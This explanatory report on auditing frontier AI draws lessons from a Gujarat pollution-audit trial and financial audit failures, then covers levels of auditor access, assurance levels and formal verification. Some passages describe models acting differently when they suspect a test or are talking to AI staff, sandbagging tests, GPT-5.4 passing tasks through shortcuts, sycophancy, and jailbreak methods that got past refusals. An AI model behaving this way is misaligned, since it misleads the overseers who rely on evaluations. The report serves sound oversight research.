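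Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work, though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

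The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
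- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors that this was possible. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what a second team found. The approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, worked out from the trial's estimates, were:

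| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 per cent.

The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For airborne particles, auditors under the usual system reported that 73 per cent of plants were at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19 per cent of plants were in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit.

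Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the reformed system, where someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked them. The improvement therefore did not come from honest firms signing up for the reform.

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the reformed plants. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment after leaving the site, one standard deviation of organic pollution was 203 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

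The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because honest reports made a serious penalty likely for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50 per cent.

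### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. An auditor whom nobody checked could pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the client. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take the samples.

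There is some separate evidence on the effects of accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but did not jump in the other group. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants if one of their clients had recently had a back-check. Neither comparison was randomised, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

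The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat's revised audit scheme of January 2015 nevertheless cited the study's findings, according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new rules require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work.

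### Enron, Wirecard and what an audit promises

Financial auditors have larger fees at stake. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing consulting fees as well as audit fees if it upset Enron, and it was checking work it had helped design. Its staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

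The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Three former heads of the stock-market regulator, the SEC, had wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that the Gujarat trial replaced.

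Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Bank balances are among the easiest items in a company's books to check, so an audit can fail even when its subject is measurable. Brundage and colleagues treat Wirecard and Enron as cases of auditors under pressure to keep a big client. But Wirecard's managers also deceived EY, and a better way of paying auditors would not necessarily have stopped them.

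The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no significant misstatement, and they have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Accountants call this mismatch the expectations gap. AI audits could easily create a similar gap if customers read "the auditor confirmed the company's test results" as "the model is safe". Brundage and colleagues think that AI audits must either openly exclude some kinds of deception or include the unusually deep access and testing needed to catch them.

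### Who inspects the auditors

The PCAOB inspects the largest American audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors take a selection of audits and judge whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits that failed this test, by year of inspection:

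| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these rates do not describe audits in general. A failed inspection also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), the industry's own body, counts one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits in the latest round. The results are worse for brokerage audits. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of those inspected in 2025.

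The Big Four's sudden improvement in inspection results may not reflect better audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a deficiency rate of 14 to 17 per cent, about twice the actual rate. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the PCAOB did not explain the improvement publicly, although it had done so the year before. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, so outsiders don't know whether the board removed any. The essay acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative. A change in which audits the inspectors picked could also have lowered the rate.

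PCAOB inspectors mostly review the auditor's work, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers took new measurements at the plants. The PCAOB's deficiency rate therefore shows how often auditors did too little to support their opinions, not how often those opinions were false.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Among other inspection methods, it could have a separate team redo an audit with the same access, which would be much closer to a back-check. They would give it several sources of funding, let more than one government appoint and remove board members, and fill much of the board from outside the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB's recent history makes involving more than one government look especially sensible. For now, even the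 basic rules are missing. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord of September 2026 asks developers to bring in outside assessors but doesn't define independence. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments.

### Who could pay for an AI audit

Philanthropy and payments from developers now fund AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe several alternatives but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence.

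If the auditee continues to pay, the usual safeguards forbid fees that depend on the result, forbid the auditor from selling the client consulting, and limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's income. The income limit is hard to meet when so few companies build frontier models, since an auditor with five equal clients gets 20 per cent of its income from each. Gujarat's usual system also had sensible safeguards in its rules, but its auditors misreported more than a quarter of readings.

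Developers could instead pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues favour separating who pays from who evaluates, without burdening taxpayers. Such a fund would resemble Gujarat's central pool, but a developer that could still choose its auditor could choose a lenient one. The researchers who ran the Gujarat trial raised the money for its pool themselves, so the trial did not test whether an industry that finances such a fund would gain influence over it.

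A public body could assign the auditors. The best evidence for this idea comes from Gujarat, where a plant could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report, though assignment was tested there only in combination with the other reforms. AI has few auditors to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in evaluating frontier AI have only a few hundred employees between them, and a purely random draw might send biology experts to audit defences against hacking. The public body would have to draw from teams qualified for the particular job. It might also keep them in place for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

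Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Credit ratings provide some indirect evidence for this. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison, by Strobl and Xia, of a rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. But an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy, so it has little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs ten or a thousand times that limit. It would also have no reason to audit for harms its policies exclude. And if developers choose their insurers, they can look for one that hires undemanding auditors.

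### Reputation and liability

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that an auditor's business depends on its credibility, since an auditor caught lying loses its clients and may face lawsuits. The argument has some support. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

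Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it had one of the most valuable reputations in its profession. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certificates for false reports, but before the trial almost nobody was checking. Such penalties deter lying only if someone is likely to discover it. A false report on an AI model could go unnoticed for years, because a dangerous model that has not yet caused harm can look just like a safe one.

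Another problem with liability is that an audit firm is usually far too small to pay for most of the damage a frontier model might do. The threat of ruin may lead good auditors to refuse the riskiest systems, and a developer might sue over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, provided that someone remains liable for the harm.

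### What a back-check could measure in AI

In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same outlet and compare its reading with the auditor's. A second team could also check some claims about AI, by rerunning a test on the same saved version of a model or confirming from the records that a safeguard was on. For these claims, an oversight body could copy the entire Gujarat package, including the bonus for accuracy.

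No instrument measures whether releasing a model would meaningfully help attackers. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators work from different assumptions about attackers and score results differently, so two honest teams may well disagree. A bonus for matching a second team's results would therefore reward auditors for guessing the prevailing opinion. Auditors could still be assigned at random and paid from a central fund, because neither step requires anyone to know the right answer. But the two parts of the Gujarat reform with some separate evidence behind them, back-checks and accuracy pay, depend on knowing that answer.

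## What an auditor can conclude from each level of access

Gujarat's auditors could walk into a plant and sample its wastewater. An AI auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, and even an honest one can conclude no more than that evidence supports. Black-box, grey-box and white-box access all concern the model itself. An auditor may also get documents, interviews with staff, and records of how the company used its computing power. For a model that might help attackers, each kind of access settles some questions and leaves others open:

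| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | Can testers get this version to write working attack code? | Is there any request that would get past its refusals? |
| Grey-box: also some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close did the model come to a harmful answer that it did not give? | Would retraining bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove? |
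| White-box: full weights and workings | Does retraining on a few harmful examples bring that ability back? | Has the company trained another, more dangerous model? |
| Documents | Which tests did the company record before release? | Did staff do what the documents describe? |
| Staff | Did anyone object to the release? | Is there a project that the interviewees know nothing about? |
| Computing records | Did the company use far more computing power than its declared projects needed? | What can the resulting models do? |

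In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to staff who can explain a company's documents, and that without it an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. Companies find it hard to keep accurate computing records, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take the figures in them on trust in less intensive audits.

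### The case against black-box audits

Early proposals for AI audits often did not specify what access auditors should have. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that an audit's usefulness depends largely on that access. All the outside audits of leading models they knew of had been black-box.

A black-box tester can prove that a model is able to write malware by getting it to do so. If every attempt fails, the tester has shown only that those requests did not work, and nobody can try every possible request. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit on how often the model would write malware, but only for requests like the ones in the test.

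With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer. This works very well on image classifiers, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. It is harder with text, because one word can't change gradually into another. Researchers have still used such methods on openly available language models to produce strings of apparent gibberish that also got past the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2. People typing ordinary requests would be very unlikely to find these strings.

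An auditor who can retrain a model can also check whether a dangerous ability is gone or only dormant. In several experiments, retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

Casper and colleagues also use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To find out whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently, an auditor with black-box access can only compare answers, while one with white-box access can also train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably isn't using that information, though the program may just be too weak to detect it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

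"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to code, training data, internal test results and other information about how a company built and used a model. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets, for example, found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The paper draws on earlier experiments and adds none of its own. It shows that deeper access makes more tests possible, but doesn't measure how much better the resulting audits are.

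*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat and carry fewer risks than tests that need deeper access. They also show how the system itself behaves, which documentation cannot. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

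The claim that black-box results reflect behaviour in practice has become harder to defend. Krywko describes August 2026 research by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, which found that models adapt to whom they think they are talking to. They tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, although the effects were small on average. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might stop its release. The model answered correctly, which looked reassuring, but the evaluators, from Apollo Research, could also read its reasoning, and in 52 per cent of samples they found signs that it suspected a test.

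Researchers use the labels for levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count access to a model's output probabilities as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues include it in a package they call black-box. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditors could see and do.

### Theft, trade secrets and secure access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator could work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities, misuse a version without safeguards, or carry know-how from one client to another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of its members'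 practice, that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary".

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors may be less of a risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit. They also point out that developers have another reason to resist closer scrutiny, which could expose weak performance or careless risk management. When Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI law in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

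Several arrangements could give auditors deep access without letting them take the model away:

- In a secure room at the company, auditors can work on the weights under supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors similarly visit nuclear facilities in person.
- A special programming interface can run an auditor's white-box tests on the developer's own servers. The auditor could first practise on a mock model. Designing such an interface is still an open problem, because some of the results it returns could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights.
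- A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, can keep the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.
- Under staged disclosure, access increases with the stakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large gain in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result.

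These arrangements protect weights better than ideas. An auditor who can't take the weights out of a secure room can still remember a good idea for training a model, so developers would still depend on confidentiality agreements and on rules about whom an auditor may work for next. Staged disclosure also requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding how closely auditors may examine it.

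Auditors also need time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and rerun the ones that went wrong.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell how much confidence an audit deserves. Their estimates of cost were very uncertain:

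| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some private documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, internal records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
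| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, any decision or process | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At **AAL-1**, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, make limited attempts to break the safeguards and interview a few key staff. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could miss an ability that takes more skill to draw out, a gap between the company's documents and its practice, or anything the company deliberately hides.

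At **AAL-2**, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and compare release records with what staff tell them. They might confirm that the test results are reliable and that the company followed its release procedure. Such an audit could well expose the developer in the earlier example who ran a trial four times and reported only the best result, but it would not reveal a secret training run or a fault in a system outside the sample.

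At **AAL-3**, auditors follow training runs and releases as they happen and monitor computing use continuously. They might state that the company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A company could still deceive them by compromising the monitoring equipment or by colluding with others.

At **AAL-4**, auditors assume the company may be trying to cheat. Separately chosen teams inspect sites without warning, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They might confirm the company has kept to agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues think checking a safety agreement between the United States and China might require this level.

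The auditor does not declare a model safe in any of these sample conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Whether the forecasts have held

The AAL-1 forecast was safe because auditors had already run pilots at that level. The AAL-2 forecast now looks several months too early. It depended on companies investing in ways to protect their secrets during audits, and on audit methods becoming more standardized.

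Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November for a first phase of similar work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Audit methods have advanced less than auditors' access has. Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

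More audits should follow. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

A full AAL-3 audit by early 2027 seems unlikely. METR's access at Anthropic resembles part of one, but AAL-3 also requires white-box access to every model, an engagement of several years, and funding from someone other than the company being audited. It is too early to judge the AAL-4 forecast, though the technology AAL-4 requires was still far from ready in January.

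### Four errors of scope

An auditor can assess a system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may end up examining only the best-behaved of a developer's systems. Besides its main product, a developer has unfinished versions, internal research models, tools with wider permissions and special versions for particular customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, a hack of an AI platform that involved an OpenAI agent. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version of the model could not have caught it.

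A company may also change the configuration after the audit. In one evaluation that OpenAI cites, the UK AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks. Letting them process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If a company raises the token limit after an audit, customers get a more capable system with the same weights. A new tool or a weaker filter could have a similar effect.

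Parts that look safe separately can be dangerous together. A model might refuse to plan an intrusion but answer a series of innocent-looking questions in separate chats, which the attacker could then combine. When the Institute's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a way of phrasing requests that got past its refusals. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that kept phrasing requests this way throughout a long task. An auditor who examined the model and the coding tool separately could have missed this attack.

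A company may run a secure product but store its weights insecurely. The public service may check passwords, limit the number of requests and watch for abuse, but none of this helps if someone copies the weights onto a USB stick and runs the model elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken secrets related to AI research from at least two frontier companies.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider a company's models, computing hardware and management together. An AAL-1 team cannot do that in a few weeks, so it has to state in its report which systems it left out.

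### Why findings expire

Once a developer replaces version 3.1 of a model with version 3.2, an auditor's findings about the old version describe weights that customers no longer use. Nobody can tell from the new weights alone which of those findings still hold.

Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, including the model version, its safeguards and how customers can use it. If any of these changed significantly, the finding would lapse or carry less weight until auditors reviewed it. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, with extra checks after a major training run, a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, including the model's responses and settings.

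One kind of monitoring checks a model's answers for a statistical "fingerprint". It might show that a company has changed the weights, but researchers don't yet know how reliable it is. They have done little work on detecting other changes, such as a new filter or new standing instructions. Even a perfectly reliable method would show only that something had changed, and auditors have not agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small adjustment did, a frequently updated model would hardly ever have a valid audit, but if the threshold were too high, dangerous changes would go unexamined.

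Auditors who work inside a company could judge changes as they happen, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. But they may grow too close to the people they are checking. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". On-site auditors can also be inattentive, as the NRC's senior inspector at Davis-Besse was.

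### What developers want from outside assessment

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum sees this as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement. It acknowledges that reviewing documents shows how a company intended its safeguards to work, but may not show how they work in practice.

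OpenAI's account is narrower and more technical. OpenAI treats outside evaluations as extra evidence for specific claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. Much of its advice is about misleading scores. For example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts, and removing those passes cut the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such checks, along with the tools and budget they gave the model. If the model is still improving as its budget rises, they should report its score as a lower bound on its ability. Following this advice would make an AAL-1 report much harder to misread.

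Both accounts are narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues envision, which include judging how well a company as a whole manages its risks. The Forum explicitly does not cover broader auditing, and OpenAI concentrates on tests of models and safeguards.

Evaluators want a larger role. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also starts from developers' safety claims, but proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify them and publish the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose what access they had, and examine training, oversight and serious incidents.

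Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, the developer chooses when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. An assessor hired only to repeat one test may never learn that the company is using a more dangerous model internally.

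## What can be verified by proof, cryptography or hardware

In early September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents working together settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can speed up without limit in a finite time. The agents took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Another of the company's models, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and check it.

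Mathematicians can accept this theorem without trusting OpenAI or its agents. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program called the kernel can check each one against the rules of logic. If a step is wrong, the kernel rejects the proof, however plausible it looks. The kernel is tiny compared with the AI that found the proof, and several groups have written their own versions of it.

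The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends a strict procedure for both. Someone trustworthy writes a file containing the theorem's statement but no proof. The AI submits its proof in a separate file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the statement has not changed, checks the proof with several independent kernels, and rejects any assumption not on an approved list.

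Proof checkers can still have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* describes one that let a malicious program get any theorem past the official kernel, even with comparator in use. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug in July.

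Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42 per cent of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Experts have to do that by reading each statement and its definitions, which is far less work than checking a long proof.

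A proof-checking kernel can only check statements written in exact terms. Nobody knows how to state "this system is safe" in such terms for a general-purpose AI system, so an auditor cannot check that claim with a kernel. Researchers have found exact terms for some much narrower properties of neural networks.

### Proving a limit on a two-neuron network

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a range of possible inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The aim is to prove that no input in the range leads to a forbidden output. Suppose a network reads a sensor value x between 0 and 3 and sets a valve to y, which must never exceed 2. It has two neurons:

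h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU, a common building block, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An engineer could test a million values of x and miss the one that breaks the limit, so a verifier analyzes the whole range at once.

The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Over the input range, h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y can be at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is above the limit, so the method can't prove that y stays within the limit. But the two neurons share an input, and h₁ can't be 3 while h₂ is 0.

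A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Since x is never negative, h₁ is simply x. ReLU never returns less than it receives, so h₂ is at least x − 1. Therefore:

y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1

The valve setting stays below 2 for every possible reading, including untested ones. Both methods either calculate exactly what the network can do or overestimate it. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that any property that holds for the overestimate must also hold for the real network. If the property fails for the overestimate, the real network may or may not satisfy it.

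A verifier can then split the problem into cases. When x is below 1, the second neuron is off and y = x, and when x is above 1, both neurons are on and y = 1. One neuron that can switch on or off gives two cases, and n such neurons can give up to 2ⁿ. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check one by one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case. It also notes that tools for large networks usually compute bounds instead, which may be too loose to give an answer.

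### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this year's problems, which included these:

| Network | Size | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 300 neurons | The turn advice meets set rules for given ranges of flight data |
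| Filter for questions to a medical chatbot | 128 hidden neurons | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its category |
| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

Other problems concerned the stability of a drone's controller and limits on the flow of electricity through a grid. In each case, someone could write the property as inequalities between numbers. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16, and their interesting properties concern meaning.

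Besides the difficulty posed by size, verifiers often cannot prove that small changes to an image would leave its label correct. One image classifier in the competition labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but a leading verifier could prove for only 66 per cent that the label stays correct when every colour value shifts by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For shifts of up to 8, a classifier trained for that range labelled 57.2 per cent of images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label holds for 35.5 per cent. On one wider network, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14 per cent of images.

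Eight of the 13 competing tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. When a verifier reports that a network breaks a rule, it supplies an input that anyone can test, but if it reports that no input breaks the rule, others mostly have to trust a large, complicated program. The organisers hope to eventually require a proof that a separate checker can confirm, as Lean does.

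Researchers are adapting these methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that its best method certified 47.9 per cent of the attention queries tested in the second layer of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, and only for very small disturbances. A standard method certified 0.2 per cent.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the answers that a model might give to one prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so its possible answers form a branching tree. The paper's program explores the most likely branches first and automatically checks every finished answer. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the unacceptable ones 0.04, with 0.06 unexplored. This proves that the chance of an acceptable answer lies between 0.90 and 0.96, with no sampling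 error.

The method works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It covers one prompt at a time, so Wadhwa and colleagues verified random samples of prompts to draw statistical conclusions about a wider population. For every model and task they tried, they found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of a set of adversarial contexts were risky. The bounds are also only as reliable as the automatic check. One of their checks looks for insecure code, and they acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

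### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. They relied on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. People could ask a powerful AI they don't trust to write a program together with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and use a simple checker to reject any program whose proof fails. However clever the AI is, it can't make a valid proof of a false statement. The Navier–Stokes result has considerably weakened an obvious objection from 2023, that such proofs would take far too much work.

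*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out three components needed to guarantee that an AI system is safe. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how insulin changes blood sugar, and the specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay under one in a million per day.

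Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world and define harm well enough for a proof of safety. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Tegmark himself co-wrote, observes that engineers can define the correctness of ordinary software against a fixed and known machine, whereas AI systems act in surroundings that their designers only partly know. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists a model of the environment among the inputs to formal verification, so any mistake in that model carries over into the result. A proof of the 737 MAX's safety that relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds could have been valid, but it would not have prevented the crashes.

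Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. It needs only as much detail as the specification and the intended use require, and where knowledge is poor, it can cautiously allow for more than could really happen. Developers can also replace a vague specification with a stricter one that is easier to define. For example, since nobody can define every harmful use of the internet, they can specify that a system "sends no data to the network". Engineers have already proved similar properties of ordinary software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has a mathematical proof against crashes and unsafe operations. Developers might therefore make more progress by proving facts about the software that confines an AI than about the AI itself.

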